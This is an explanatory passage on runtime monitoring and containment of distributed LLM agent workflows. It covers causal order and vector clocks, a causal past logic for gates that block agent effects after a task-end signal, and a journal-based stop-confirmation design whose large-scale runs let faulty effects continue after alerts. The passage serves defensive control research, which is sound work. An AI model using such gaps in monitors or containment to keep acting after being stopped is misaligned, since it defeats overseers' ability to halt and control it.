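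A monitor that collects records from several machines may be unable to tell whether an email came before or after the end signal, because the machines' clocks can disagree and records can arrive out of order. Distributed systems therefore use causal order. One event comes before another if it happened earlier on the same machine, if it was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. If no chain connects the email and the end signal in either direction, neither came first in causal order.

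Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, builds a logic on this order. Besides the usual past-time operators, it has @B(φ), which means that φ holds at the latest event of agent *B* that the current agent can know about. If *H* is the harness, a gate on another machine could admit an effect only when this formula is true:

@H(¬e S u)

To evaluate such formulas, each agent keeps a vector clock, a list of how many events it has on record for each agent. It attaches this list and the latest truth values to every message. The receiver compares the sender's list with its own and copies any entry where the sender's count is higher. If the end signal is the harness's fifth event, a gate whose list shows four events for the harness has no record of the signal yet.

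In Bollig's example, one agent merges a code change after another has reported that its tests passed. A later test has already failed, but the report of that failure is still in transit. The merge is correct under the causal logic because an agent can decide only on what it knows. A quiescence gate has the same limit. If the end signal is still in transit, the gate can evaluate the formula correctly and still admit a late email. To prevent the email, the harness must wait for confirmation from the gate before it reports that the task has ended.

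Bollig proved that the monitor's output matches the logic's definition and checked the proof by computer. In the code-review example, the monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a larger test, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

The formulas are easy to get wrong. Bollig had GPT-6 Astra write two workflows three times each. All six final versions worked, but in one run the model first put "since" outside the @ operator, and its own tests exposed the mistake. In a quiescence gate, the same mistake would produce (¬@H(e)) S @H(u), which checks only the latest harness event known at each of the gate's own events. If the harness records the task's end and then a log entry before its next message reaches the gate, the latest known event is the log entry, so the gate doesn't detect the end and keeps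 the task open.

Zhan and colleagues' Airlock also does not rely on a global order of events. Each site keeps its own ordered journal. When a site applies a stop command, it replies with its current position in the journal, and the central controller counts the stop as confirmed only after reading the journal up to that position. In the 279 runs where the controller confirmed containment, no faulty effect committed afterwards. Confirmation took a median of 0.18 seconds on the main workflows.

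The design worked much worse with 63 agents spread over 16 to 63 simulated sites. The controller typically fell between 27 and 91 seconds behind the journals. It didn't confirm containment in any of the 22 runs and correctly marked the result as indeterminate. But faulty effects continued after the alert in 21 of them, because the controller couldn't block actions it hadn't yet read from the journals. A lease at each site would still expire on time, because it doesn't depend on the controller catching up.
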